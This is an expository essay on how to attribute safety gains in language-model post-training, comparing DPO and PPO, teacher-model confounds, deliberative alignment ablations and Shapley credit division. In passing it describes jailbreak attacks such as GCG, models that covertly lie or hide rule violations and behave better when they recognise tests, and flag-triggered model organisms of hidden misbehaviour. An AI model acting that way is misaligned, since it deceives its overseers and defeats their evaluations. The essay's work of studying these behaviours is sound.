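Data had the largest effect by far, although the table exaggerates it by comparing the range across 14 datasets with the difference between only two options. The two datasets of votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where volunteers compare chatbots, produced the lowest scores. Without them, the average score still ranges from 56.2 to 61.0 and the safety score from 89.5 to 93.1.

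PPO's 2.3-point safety gain over DPO also depends on Chatbot Arena. Training on its 2023 votes lowered safety from 91.8 to 67.3 with DPO and to 79.4 with PPO. On the other four datasets, PPO's safety score averaged 0.2 points lower than DPO's. PPO did less damage with one harmful dataset, but a developer with ordinary preference data should expect no safety gain from switching from DPO to PPO.

Truthfulness results were similarly uneven. PPO scored lower on four datasets, by 8 points on one of them, but 2.2 points higher on UltraFeedback, which gave the best results overall. So whether PPO raises or lowers truthfulness depends on the data. Ivison and colleagues could see this because they repeated the comparison on five datasets. They varied the reward model and prompts only on UltraFeedback, so those effects might differ on other datasets. The effect of the prompts did change with the base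 model. Broader prompts lowered the original model's average by 0.4 points, but lowered Llama 3 8B's from 65.8 to 58.9.

A better reward model can improve best-of-N a lot while barely improving RLHF, which matters when choosing between the two methods. Ivison and colleagues had each reward model pick from the same 16 answers per prompt, so that only the scoring differed. On the tests with long written answers, the 70B model's picks scored 10.3 points above the starting model, and the 13B model's picks scored 5.8 points above it. Yet PPO with the 70B model gained only 0.6 points over PPO with the 13B model, mostly from school mathematics.

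### More data or more passes

A larger dataset usually means more training steps, so its benefit could come from the data or from the compute. In Ivison and colleagues' results, the model trained with DPO scored 67.4 on truthfulness with all 500,000 StackExchange pairs, but only 56.2 with the 60,908-pair sample. That difference is larger than the effect of PPO on any dataset, but it could come from the extra data, the extra compute, or both.

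Gao and colleagues separated them in a small test within their study of reward model overoptimisation, whose scaling formulas appear above. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons had barely beaten chance, and the researchers wondered whether those models had simply had too few training steps. They compared three runs:

| Run | Distinct comparisons | Passes | Training steps | Gold score |
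|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | n | 1 | s | Baseline |
| Repeated | n | 4 | 4s | No change |
| Large | 4n | 1 | 4s | Substantially better |

The repeated and large runs use the same compute, so the difference between them is due to the data. The small and repeated runs use the same data, and the extra compute brought no improvement. Comparing only the small and large runs would not have shown whether data or compute caused the difference.

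The result may not hold for other kinds of training. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) also fixed the number of updates, but trained two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters to imitate long worked solutions. Training on fewer examples for more passes gave better scores on competition mathematics and hard science questions. The results may differ because a comparison's label carries at most one bit, which a reward model can learn in one pass, while a worked solution contains thousands of tokens to learn from. In either case, if researchers report only the number of examples or only the compute, readers cannot tell which one mattered.

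### Fresh answers or a new loss

PPO's lead over DPO could come from its loss or from training on fresh answers. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) varied the two separately. The researchers trained DPO on answers the model itself generated, and changed how often the copy generating them was updated to the latest version. The same reward model ranked the answers in every run. They also ran GRPO, a relative of PPO that samples a group of answers to each prompt and rewards each one by how far it exceeds the group's average.

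| Training of Llama 3.1 8B | AlpacaEval win rate | MATH-500 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.3% | 47.4% |
| DPO, all answers from the starting model | 53.2% | 53.7% |
| DPO, new writer every 10 updates | 81.6% | 57.2% |
| DPO, new writer every update | 83.1% | 58.7% |
| GRPO, new writer every update | 75.2% | 58.1% |

AlpacaEval uses a language model to judge how helpful answers are, and a separate set of runs produced the mathematics scores. Going from ordinary DPO to GRPO raises the AlpacaEval win rate by 22.0 points, which splits into

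$$22.0 = \underbrace{(83.1 - 53.2)}_{\text{fresh answers: } +29.9} + \underbrace{(75.2-83.1)}_{\text{change of algorithm: } -7.9}$$

A team that compared only ordinary DPO with GRPO would have credited the reinforcement learning algorithm with a gain that came from the training answers. Some or all of PPO's small lead in Ivison and colleagues' experiments may also have come from the answers. Lanchantin and colleagues ran no safety tests, so the size of the effect on refusals or truthfulness is unknown.

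Changing only the loss has made little difference in controlled tests. Li trained a 1.5B-parameter model with DPO and 19 variants of it, five times each, using the same mathematics data and optimiser. No variant was significantly better than plain DPO. The best, ORPO, scored 4.1 points higher (p = 0.013). That would pass the usual 0.05 threshold in a paper about ORPO alone, but Li required p below 0.0026 because there were 19 comparisons.

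SimPO, another variant, scored 11.5 points below DPO at 1.5B but had the highest score at 7B, with 85.8% against 83.9% for DPO and 76.4% for fine-tuning on correct solutions. Much of its lead over fine-tuning seems to come from format. Under a looser rule for finding the final answer, SimPO loses 4.9 points, falling to about 80.9%, and fine-tuning gains 3.9, rising to about 80.3%. The training data also differed, since fine-tuning used reference solutions and the preference methods used pairs that the model had generated.

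### The teacher confound

Many safety datasets contain answers that a stronger model wrote or selected. Training on another model's output, called distillation, passes on that model's behaviour along with whatever the new method was supposed to teach. If a safety score then rises, the gain may be due to the stronger model rather than the new method.

The clearest test comes from Shen, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Adversarial Safety Alignment*. Their method, AdvSafe, collects 1,000 successful jailbreaks and has a teacher model explain what each one conceals, why it works and how to refuse it. A 7B student then trains on the explanations. The researchers changed the teacher and kept the student:

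| Author of the explanations | Attack success, HarmBench | Attack success, WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| (No training) | 79.8% | 54.2% |
| The student itself | 76.8% | 53.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 51.3% | 25.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 14.3% | 4.4% |

Attack success on HarmBench fell by 65.5 points with DeepSeek-V3.2 as teacher, but by only 3 points with the student as its own teacher. The smaller drop amounts to 12 of 400 prompts and could be chance. Nearly all of the package's gain therefore depends on a strong teacher. The format of the explanations may still matter, but showing that would require having the same teacher write ordinary refusals to the same jailbreaks.

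Shen and colleagues conclude that self-distillation is much less effective, and dispute ThinkSafe, an earlier method in which the student writes its own safety data. But their own results weaken this conclusion, because attack success on HarmBench fell to 48.0% when they trained the same student with ThinkSafe on 1,000 examples. A 7B model apparently can't explain sophisticated jailbreaks well enough to learn from its own explanations, but it can learn from refusals it wrote on instruction.

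Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), who introduced *ThinkSafe*, also tested the effect of changing the teacher, the model that writes the training data. In their method, they tell the student that a prompt is harmful and that it should refuse, record its reasoning and refusal, discard anything that the classifier Llama Guard 3 marks as unsafe, and train the student on the rest without the instruction. When larger models from the same family wrote the data, the balance between safety and reasoning did not consistently improve. They also swapped data between two small models from different families. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B gained 14.3 points on their safety average with data from Qwen3-1.7B, compared with 8.0 with its own. But swapping lowered reasoning scores for both models, by 22.6 points for Qwen3-1.7B.

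In another control, Lee and colleagues removed the refusal instruction but kept the student and the classifier. Qwen3-8B then had a safety average of 21.3% (lower is safer), compared with 19.6% before any training and 4.5% with the full method. This control also changed which prompts were kept, because it kept a prompt only if all five sampled answers were safe. A prompt that the model answers safely half the time passes that filter only 3% of the time, so the filter removes most of the hard prompts. The experiment therefore can't separate the instruction's contribution to the gain from the contribution of keeping difficult prompts.

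In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) paired seven teachers with six students, using the same prompts and filter throughout. Larger teachers gave safer answers themselves but did not reliably produce safer students. Weak teachers consistently harmed their students' general ability. A 14B student lost about half of its score on general tests after learning from a 1.5B teacher.

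With preference pairs, answers from a stronger model can make safety worse. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *More is Less*, trained six models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with DPO on the same 10,000 safety prompts and changed only where the answers came from. Averaged over the six models, the attack success rates were:

| Preferred answer | Rejected answer | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's | The model's own | 54% |
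| Best of six models' answers, by reward model | Worst of the same answers | 28% |
| Original answers, chosen by people | Original answers, rejected by people | 26% |
| Best of 11 models' answers, by reward model | Worst of the same answers | 22% |
| Best of the model's own, by reward model | Worst of the model's own | 14% |

Wang and colleagues think GPT-4o's answers were too easy to recognise. A simple classifier could separate them from the model's own almost perfectly, so DPO could reduce its loss by learning GPT-4o's style and nothing about safety. Matching the two groups of answers for length, format or relevance did not help in a similar condition that used human-chosen answers. The first and last rows also differ in labelling, since the rejected answer in the first could be a safe refusal. It is fairer to compare the three rows that share a reward model, where using only the model's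 own answers lowers attack success by 8 to 14 points. This approach had the lowest attack success rate for all six models, though sometimes by only 2 or 3 of 100 test prompts.

This complicates the finding in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) that the quality of the preferred answers matters most. GPT-4o's answers were presumably better than a 7B model's, and training on them did not hurt performance on general tests.

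Filtering the data can also account for part of a gain. *STAR-1* (2025) compared sets of 1,000 examples. Examples that a language model had scored highly beat a random sample from an older dataset, SafeChain, by 25.2% on safety, while medium-scoring examples from the same recipe beat it by 13.4%. Roughly half of the advantage therefore remained with weaker filtering. Llama Guard both filtered the training data and judged the results in ThinkSafe and in Pathmanathan and Huang's experiments, which could favour student models that had learned what Llama Guard accepts.

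Two further findings limit what researchers can learn by changing the teacher. First, in *EOPSA* (2026), two models trained by self-distillation surpassed their fixed teacher, ending with 137% and 103% of its safety gain, so even a full account of the teacher's behaviour may not explain the student's. Second, inspecting the data may not reveal what the teacher passed on. In one experiment in *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (2026), a model generates data under an instruction to be evil, and the researchers leave that instruction out of the student's training set.

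### What researchers can hold equal

Preference datasets are simple to compare because researchers can keep the training algorithm fixed, as *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) does with DPO. Comparing algorithms is harder. In PPO, the model generates the answers it trains on, and these change as the model changes. PPO and DPO therefore can't train on identical examples, but researchers can fix four other things.

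- **Prompts.** Both methods draw on the same list of requests, so neither gets extra practice on the kind of attack in the test.
- **Label budget.** Both use the same number of human comparisons, or the same number of calls to a model that labels answers.
- **Labeller.** The same people or the same reward model judge the answers for both.
- **Tokens.** Both generate and train on the same amount of text, or the researchers report each amount.

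Ivison and colleagues fixed the first two for DPO and PPO, and noted that PPO also used answers it generated during training. This extra text can be substantial. With 60,000 pairs and 300 tokens per answer, one pass of DPO covers 36 million answer tokens. PPO's reward model covers the same 36 million, and the language model then writes and trains on at least 18 million more. Giving DPO an extra half-pass over its pairs would equalise the tokens, but would not improve the results if Gao and colleagues' finding carries over.

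A more informative control gives DPO fresh answers too. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) calls it "not fair" to compare a method that learns online with DPO trained only on offline data, and builds a version of DPO that also collects new feedback. *Humanline* (2025) includes the opposite adjustment, an offline GRPO that treats the preferred and rejected answers in an existing dataset as its group, so it can train on the same pairs as DPO. The first design compares the losses as developers would run them, while the second compares them on identical data but removes the fresh answers that people choose GRPO for.

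Giving every method the same number of examples can also be unfair. Shen and colleagues cut every baseline that uses a lot of data to 1,000 examples, including SafeChain, which normally uses 40,000. This shows which method does best with little data, but a developer who already has 40,000 examples would want the comparison at that size.

### Is a better reward model cheating?

PPO can use a reward model that is larger than the language model or was trained on more preference data. One view is that this makes a comparison with DPO unfair, because a 70B reward model adds a 70B model's knowledge to training, much as a strong teacher does, and extra preference data would probably have helped DPO too. Ivison and colleagues' best PPO model leads their best DPO model by 1.8 points on average. On this view, only 1.2 of those points are due to the algorithm, because the other 0.6 came from replacing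 the 13B reward model with the 70B one.

Defenders of PPO can answer that its main advantage is the separate reward model. Developers can use a large reward model to train a smaller model, and can train on prompts that nobody has labelled. When Ivison and colleagues used the 70B reward model with prompts from the training set of a school mathematics benchmark, accuracy on that benchmark rose from 46% to 62%. Ordinary DPO cannot use unlabelled prompts, so a rule that forbids them would remove a real advantage of PPO.

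The argument is much weaker once DPO trains on fresh answers, since the same reward model can then rank them. When Lanchantin and colleagues trained DPO this way, it performed about as well as GRPO. It is reasonable to count a reward model as part of PPO if it is trained on the same pairs and from a base model of the same size. But either algorithm can use a reward model that is larger or trained on more data, so a comparison that gives one only to PPO measures the package gain.

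## Safety pipelines with several stages: removing one part at a time

Preference training is often only one stage of a safety pipeline. Developers may also generate safety data, filter it, fine-tune a model on it and then apply reinforcement learning, and a better final score could come from any of these parts. Researchers divide the credit by running ablations, which repeat the pipeline with parts removed. How much credit each part gets depends on which combinations they run, and on whether a shortened pipeline may use the compute that the missing part would have used.

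### Deliberative alignment

In December 2024 Melody Guan and colleagues at OpenAI introduced deliberative alignment, which they used for the safety training of o1 and related models that reason in writing before they answer. The model learns the text of OpenAI's safety policies and learns to reason about them when a request arrives. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes four stages:

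1. Researchers take a reasoning model trained only to be helpful, put the relevant policy in its system prompt, and record its reasoning and answers to safety-related requests.
2. A reward model that also has the policy scores these records, and the researchers discard the poor ones.
3. They delete the policy from the prompts and fine-tune the model on what is left, so that it has to recall the policy from memory.
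4. They apply reinforcement learning, with the same reward model scoring the model's answers.

In OpenAI's example, a user writes in a simple letter-substitution cipher, asking for a payment method that the police can't trace. The trained model decodes the message, works out that the policy forbids helping, and refuses.

The first three stages are a form of context distillation, so the control for a distilled prompt applies here too. That control is the helpful-only model with the policy in its prompt, which might already be as safe as the model after stage 3.

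In OpenAI's main results, o1 resisted jailbreaks better than GPT-4o and also refused fewer harmless requests, so a general tendency to refuse doesn't explain the gain. But the comparison can't credit the gain to any one part of the pipeline, because o1 reasons before answering and GPT-4o does not. The test may also have favored o1. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *On Deliberative Alignment* that people had essentially designed the test's jailbreaks against models without deliberative alignment.

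Guan and colleagues' ablation compared models with neither safety stage, supervised training alone, reinforcement learning alone, and both. According to the paper's introduction, which *LLMs之o3* reprints beside a Chinese translation, the supervised stage "provides a strong prior" and reinforcement learning refines the model's safety reasoning. This comparison also varies the amount of safety training, since a model with both stages gets more than a model with one. Removing reinforcement learning doesn't remove the reward model, which has already filtered the supervised data, so the credit given to reinforcement learning is for a second use of the same reward model.

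*Think-Reflect-Revise* (2025) has the same four-way design, for a policy-based method applied to a model that reads images and text. These are the average shares of safe answers under three jailbreak attacks:

| | No reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| No supervised training | 43.9% | 81.6% |
| Supervised training | 90.2% | Almost 100% |

The researchers concluded that both stages are indispensable. Their numbers support something weaker, because supervised training alone supplies 46 of the roughly 56 points.

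### Three ways to divide the credit

Suppose a pipeline has two parts, A and B. Attack success is 40% with neither part, 20% with A alone, 22% with B alone and 18% with both. Researchers could divide the 22-point improvement in three ways:

| Design | Credit to A | Credit to B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out (remove each part from the full pipeline) | 22 − 18 = 4 | 20 − 18 = 2 | 6 |
| Add-one-in (add each part to the baseline) | 40 − 20 = 20 | 40 − 22 = 18 | 38 |
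| Shapley value (average over both orders) | (20 + 4)/2 = 12 | (18 + 2)/2 = 10 | 22 |

A and B overlap, much as steering and a written prompt can. If they worked independently, A would let through half of the attacks and B 55% of those, leaving 11% instead of 18%. Leave-one-out therefore gives each part too little credit, because when one is removed, the other still stops some of the same attacks. *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations* (2021) describes the extreme case, in which two parts play an identical role and only one is necessary. Leave-one-out then gives both zero credit. *Portfolio Performance Attribution via Shapley Value* (2021), which uses Shapley values to divide investment returns, shows that leave-one-out credits need not add up to the whole gain.

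The Shapley value comes from game theory. For $k$ parts, let $v(S)$ be the drop in attack success from a pipeline that contains the set of parts $S$. The credit to part $i$ is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(k-|S|-1)!}{k!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big]$$

where $N$ is the set of all parts. The fraction is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the parts in $S$ come before $i$. The credits always sum to the full gain.

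The Shapley value is best treated as a summary, even though its shares sum correctly, because no decision about this pipeline changes attack success by 12 points. A developer evaluating A needs either the 4-point or the 20-point figure, depending on whether B is already in place. For *Think-Reflect-Revise*, if the full pipeline is counted as 100% safe, the Shapley value credits supervised training with about 32 points and reinforcement learning with about 24, while leave-one-out credits them with 18 and 10.

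Parts can also depend on one another. *Reasoning over Boundaries* (2025) tested all eight combinations of the steps in a three-step method for reasoning about rules at answer time, and found that any single step brought only a small improvement. When parts depend on one another this way, adding each part alone to the baseline (add-one-in) gives it too little credit, and the credits from removing each part alone from the full method (leave-one-out) can sum to more than the whole gain.

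Many papers add components one after another, which tests only one of the possible orders. *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* (2026) does this with four components on Qwen3-8B. Adding supervision from safe reference answers lowered the average safety error from 5.2% to 2.4%. The last two components then lowered wrongful refusals of harmless requests from 14.4% to 1.2%. The earlier components may have caused some of those refusals, in which case the last two would have had fewer to remove if they had been added earlier.

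### What later tests of the stages found

The same experiment suggests why supervised training and reinforcement learning might depend on each other. If a model answers an attack safely only 1% of the time, 92% of GRPO groups of eight answers contain no safe one. If the reward depends only on whether an answer is safe, all eight rewards in such a group equal the group's average, so the model learns nothing from that prompt. If supervised training raises the safe share to 50%, fewer than 1 group in 100 is all safe or all unsafe. In *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment*, the reference answers raised the share of safe samples during training from 24% to 50%.

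Other experiments give conflicting results about which stage matters more. *Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning alone left a safety gap of more than 10% at three model sizes. That comparison removed both the supervised stage and the paper's framework for looking up policies, so the gap measures their combined effect. In contrast, *Beyond SFT* (2025) reports consistent safety gains from reinforcement learning and unstable ones from supervised training. Its models could already reason, and may have produced enough safe answers for reinforcement learning to work with.

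The written policy has had mixed results outside OpenAI. *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes* (Jin, Wu and colleagues) found that making open models refer to detailed safety rules improved harmlessness inconsistently and made the models systematically less helpful. Training on example cases worked better. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) cites an experiment in which simple reasoning data gave comparable safety. Open models may reason too poorly to apply a long policy, so neither result shows that the policy text failed to help o1.

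The effect of extra reasoning at answer time, another part of the package, seems to depend on training. Mowshowitz notes that o1 did somewhat better on safety with more computation at answer time. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, switched reasoning on and off in Qwen3 models without changing the weights. Reasoning raised the share of unsafe answers at all four sizes, from 31.7% to 40.8% at 1.7B and from 18.3% to 20.0% at 8B, though the 8B change could be due to chance. Extra reasoning is therefore unlikely to account for o1's safety unless the model has also learned what to reason about.

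Neither training stage removes all of the original model's unsafe behaviour. Pathmanathan and Huang sampled eight answers from each of their students and returned the one whose internal activations least resembled the original model's. This reduced attack success by a relative 28% to 35% after supervised training and 22% to 48% after reinforcement learning. To control for the extra sampling, they also picked one of the eight answers at random, which changed attack success by less than 3%, so the gain came from the selection rule. The rule also lowered scores after supervised training, by 7.6% on GSM8K and 11.4% on MMLU.

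*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* later applied deliberative alignment to scheming. It trained o3 and o4-mini on a policy against covert actions, such as lying or hiding rule violations, again using supervised training followed by reinforcement learning. Covert actions fell a lot but did not disappear, and part of the drop probably occurred because the models could tell they were being tested. An ablation of the two stages would not reveal this, because a stage that taught models to recognise tests would appear to make them safer. Later training for capability also eroded the gain, so an ablation done before such training can overstate a stage's lasting benefit.

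### Open pipelines, stage by stage

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) publishes its models after every stage. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024), in *Tülu 3*, trained Llama 3.1 base models with supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Their safety score averages six tests, and higher is safer:

| Model size | After supervised training | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
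|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 93.1 | 87.2 | 85.5 |
| 70B | 94.4 | 89.0 | 88.3 |
| 405B | 87.7 | 85.5 | 86.7 |

All three models were safest after the first stage. DPO lowered safety by 2 to 6 points but made the models much better at chat, with the 8B model's AlpacaEval win rate rising from 12.4% to 33.5%. Safety may have fallen because the judge that ranked the answers for DPO rated helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness, but not harmlessness. These results cover only one order of the stages, and DPO might well have improved safety in a model that had not yet learned to refuse anything.

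Lambert and colleagues also retrained the 8B supervised model without its three safety datasets, which supply 12% of the prompts. The safety score fell from 93.1 to 74.7, while the average of the other 11 tests fell only from 57.1 to 56.5. Removing the safety data also shortened the training run, but this is unlikely to explain the drop, because the safety score was 93.5 when they instead removed the mathematics data, about a third of the prompts.

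The remaining 74.7 is still far above the 43.5 and 47.8 scored by two other teams' supervised models built on Llama 3 or 3.1 8B. Much of Tülu 3's safety must therefore come from data not labelled as safety data. GPT-4o wrote many of the answers in that data, so Tülu 3 may have learned some of GPT-4o's caution from them.

OLMo 3, which Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, introduced as a successor to Ai2's earlier open models, comes in a Think version that reasons before answering and an Instruct version that answers directly. Latif and colleagues measured unsafe answers from the published 7B models on two safety benchmarks:

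| Model | SORRY-Bench | AILuminate |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 39.0% | 35.4% |
| Think, after supervised training | 8.9% | 13.8% |
| Think, final | 7.6% | 15.3% |
| Instruct, after supervised training | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| Instruct, final | 3.9% | 9.8% |

DPO made both versions less safe here too. Latif and colleagues warn that Think and Instruct differ in training data and objectives, so the gap between them can't be attributed to reasoning. Instruct also has more training. According to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), its supervised stage starts from the supervised Think model and adds about 2.2 million examples. The fall from 8.9% to 3.0% is therefore the change over one extra stage of training, not a difference between parallel branches.

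Ai2 also released models trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model. Their unsafe rates on SORRY-Bench ranged from 10.3% when trained on instruction-following to 55.7% when trained on general tasks. Results from an ablation arm called "reinforcement learning only" are therefore hard to interpret unless the paper describes the reward and the prompts.

### Spending the removed stage's budget

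An ordinary ablation removes a stage together with its compute. If supervised training takes 100 GPU-hours and reinforcement learning takes 300, the supervised-only arm gets a quarter of the full pipeline's compute, and any loss of safety could come from that difference. A compute-matched ablation uses the 300 hours for something else, such as longer supervised training or more filtered examples. In the worked example, if A alone reached 19% instead of 20% when also given B's compute, B's leave-one-out credit would fall from 2 points to 1.

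The replacement for a removed stage has to be something a competent developer would choose. Lambert and colleagues found no benefit from more than two passes of supervised training in an early test. Expanding a DPO dataset from 64,000 to 383,000 pairs by re-pairing answers to the same prompts did not help on average either, although adding new prompts did. A control that uses the same compute to repeat data or prompts is therefore easy to beat. For deliberative alignment, a stronger control would be rejection-sampling fine-tuning on new safety prompts, with the same reward model choosing the answers. This control keeps the reward model and compute the same and removes only the reinforcement learning algorithm.

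Removing data needs a similar control. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) tests whether harmful examples in the Tülu data make models less safe, and includes a control that drops examples at random. One of its attacks, GCG, appends an automatically optimised string to the request. For Qwen 3 1.7B, GCG succeeded 47.7% of the time with all the data, 52.0% after random removal and 37.0% after targeted removal. Choosing the right examples therefore lowered attack success by 15 points compared with random removal, but by only 11 compared with the full dataset. Under a second attack, random removal made almost no difference, while targeted removal still lowered attack success by 5 to 7 points.

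### Tuning and repeating each arm

Settings that suit the full pipeline may not suit a reduced one. Lambert and colleagues trained their 70B model with DPO on two mixtures of preference data at several learning rates. The scores below are averages over their tests:

| Learning rate | First mixture | Final mixture |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0000002 | 71.2 | 74.4 |
| 0.0000005 | 72.7 | 71.1 |

The final mixture beats the other by 3.2 points at the lower rate but trails it by 1.6 at the higher one. With each mixture at its own best rate, the final mixture leads by 1.6. An ablation that used the final mixture's best rate for both would have doubled its measured advantage. Removing a whole stage changes the training more than swapping mixtures does, so the risk of such an error is probably greater. Ettinger and colleagues ran each stage of OLMo 3's later training several times with different settings,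 and a reduced pipeline should be tuned the same way.

Each arm also needs several runs. Five random seeds for the 8B supervised model gave overall averages between 59.8 and 60.1, so the drops of 1.2 to 2.1 points from removing one kind of data are clearly larger than seed noise. At 70B, three seeds gave 70.0, 71.8 and 72.6, so drops of that size could be noise. In attack tests, *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) found that models with the same training recipe fail on different attacks, so a difference between two arms on a few jailbreaks may only reflect the seed.

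### The cost of testing every combination

A full factorial design runs every combination of parts, which takes $2^k$ pipelines for $k$ parts. Three parts need 8 pipelines, five need 32 and ten need 1,024, before any repeats or tuning. Ettinger and colleagues report about nine days of post-training for their 32B model on a cluster of 1,024 GPUs. That costs roughly $440,000 at their price of $2 per GPU-hour, including the search over settings. Eight such pipelines would cost about $3.5 million, more than the $2.75 million they estimate for training the whole model once.

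Pipelines can share work, which somewhat reduces the compute needed to test every combination of stages. Every combination that includes supervised training can start from the same supervised model. A three-stage pipeline then needs seven stage runs to cover all eight combinations, instead of the twelve needed to train each from scratch. Some combinations can also be skipped because they make no sense, such as filtering data that no stage uses.

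Testing the removals on smaller models saves much more compute. Supervised training and DPO for Tülu 3 took about 270 GPU-hours at 8B and 4,400 at 70B, so sixteen small runs use about as much compute as one large run. But the results might not carry over to larger models. In Tülu 3, DPO lowered safety at every size, while the final stage lowered it at 8B and 70B but raised it at 405B.

Fractional designs run a chosen subset of the combinations. With three parts, researchers might run only A alone, B alone, C alone and all three, and estimate each part's effect by comparing the two pipelines that include it with the two that don't. This works if the parts act separately. Suppose A and B behave as in the worked example and C does nothing at all. The four attack success rates are then 20%, 22%, 40% and 18%, and the estimated benefit of C is

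$$\frac{20+22}{2}-\frac{40+18}{2} = -8 \text{ points}$$

Part C appears to make the model much less safe because the design can't distinguish C's effect from the overlap between A and B. Safety measures overlap often enough that testing such a small fraction of the combinations is risky. With five parts, a well-chosen half of the 32 combinations can separate all the single effects and pairwise overlaps, provided interactions among three or more parts are negligible.

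Testing only the part a paper claims as new takes the fewest runs. If the novelty is giving the reward model the written policy, two arms are enough, one with the policy and one without, both tuned and given the same compute. Elasky and colleagues did something similar when they cut the rebuttals from judged debate. This comparison measures the part's leave-one-out credit, which is its gain when the other parts are present, and the gain may be much larger in a pipeline that lacks them. Removing each part in turn and also running each part alone takes $2k+2$ pipelines for three or more parts, counting the full pipeline and one with none of the parts. For five parts, that is 12 pipelines instead of the 32 needed to test every combination. If a part's credits from the two tests differ greatly, it overlaps with the others or depends on them.

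## Tuning effort and number of attempts

Baselines need tuning just as the arms of an ablation do. In one of the best-documented cases, from research on image classifiers, an old method matched years of gains credited to newer algorithms when researchers stopped its training at the right time.

### Stopping at the right moment

An attacker can often fool an image classifier by changing each pixel by an amount too small for a person to notice. Adversarial training prepares the classifier by training it on such altered images. For a network $f$ with weights $\theta$, images $x_i$, labels $y_i$ and loss $\ell$, it solves

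$$\min_\theta \sum_i \max_{\delta\in\Delta} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta),\,y_i\big)$$

The inner part searches for the most damaging change $\delta$ within the allowed set $\Delta$, and the outer part adjusts the weights to withstand it. The basic method does the inner search by projected gradient descent (PGD), which starts from a random change, repeatedly moves each pixel a small step in the direction that raises the loss, and trims any change that exceeds the limit. The best-known successor, TRADES, balances accuracy on ordinary images against accuracy under attack.

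In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) found that both methods get worse if they run too long. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the robust error (the share of test images misclassified under attack) was lowest soon after the first cut in the learning rate and then rose.

| Method | Robust error at the end of training | Robust error at the best moment |
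|---|---|---|
| Basic adversarial training | 51.4% | 43.2% |
| TRADES | 50.6% | 44.1% |

The TRADES code stopped training one epoch (one pass over the data) after that cut, whereas the original basic method trained to the end. TRADES leads by 7.3 points when its best result is compared with the basic method's final result, but the basic method leads by 0.9 points when both are compared at their best. Rice and colleagues also tested the basic method with the network design and attack from the TRADES paper and got 42.3%, compared with the published 43.4%.

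They had chosen when to stop training by looking at the test set, which could make the error look lower than it really was. So they repeated the experiment on a smaller network and used 1,000 images held out from training to choose the stopping point. The robust error was 46.9%, compared with 46.7% when they used the test set, so looking at the test set had helped very little. Of the other remedies they tried, only extra data clearly improved on early stopping. Adding 500,000 images labelled by another classifier lowered the smaller network's error to 40.2%, though the error varied so much between epochs that this gain also depended on choosing the right one.

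The comparison with TRADES was still uneven in another way. Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, examined about twenty papers and found that their basic settings differed widely. One was weight decay, which pulls a network's weights towards zero during training. Raising it from 0.0001 to 0.0005, both common values, increased the basic method's accuracy under a PGD attack from 49.5% to 56.6%. TRADES had used 0.0002 and Rice and colleagues 0.0005. Here is the accuracy of both methods under AutoAttack, a stronger combination of four attacks, with the same network and early stopping:

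| Weight decay | Basic method | TRADES |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0002 | 48.7% | 50.9% |
| 0.0005 | 52.2% | 53.8% |

The basic method leads by 1.3 points when each method uses its own team's setting. TRADES leads by 2.2 or 1.6 points when both use the same setting, depending on the setting. Early stopping therefore accounts for most of the original gain, but TRADES itself probably adds about 2 points, which its lower weight decay had hidden.

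The choice of when to stop training still affects results. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) introduces a method that performs about as well as its baselines when all of them stop early, but much better when all train to the end, because the baselines overfit. The method's advantage is that it removes the need to find the right stopping point. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) lists data augmentation and several other remedies for this overfitting, which is more severe when the attacker may make larger changes to the input.

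### A learning rate that was too low

Poor tuning can also make ordinary safety training look useless. To study whether training removes hidden misbehaviour, researchers build "model organisms", which are models made to misbehave in certain situations. Experiments in 2026 mostly used a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters. In one experiment, researchers prompted the model to mention elephants if a flag was 0 and cats, which stood for misbehaviour, if it was 1. The corrective training was ordinary fine-tuning on flag-0 prompts, with answers about elephants written by GPT-4o-mini. The model already behaved well on those prompts, so the experiment tested whether training would make it mention elephants on flag-1 prompts too.

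In several such settings, this worked at a high learning rate but not at a standard one. One might expect a rate ten times lower to need about ten times as many steps. The researchers compared rates that differed by a factor of 6 to 30, and the lower rate sometimes failed even with six times the expected number of steps, or 60 times as many steps for a tenfold difference in rate. In some settings, even 500 times as many steps were not enough. In their summary, the researchers more cautiously estimate that training at a standard rate is perhaps 50 times slower than training at a rate ten times higher.

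The high rate often damaged the model's other abilities, but training on a few dozen of its own earlier answers usually reversed most of the damage. The number of steps needed also varied by up to almost a factor of four between runs that differed only in random seed, which is much too little to explain a factor of 60.

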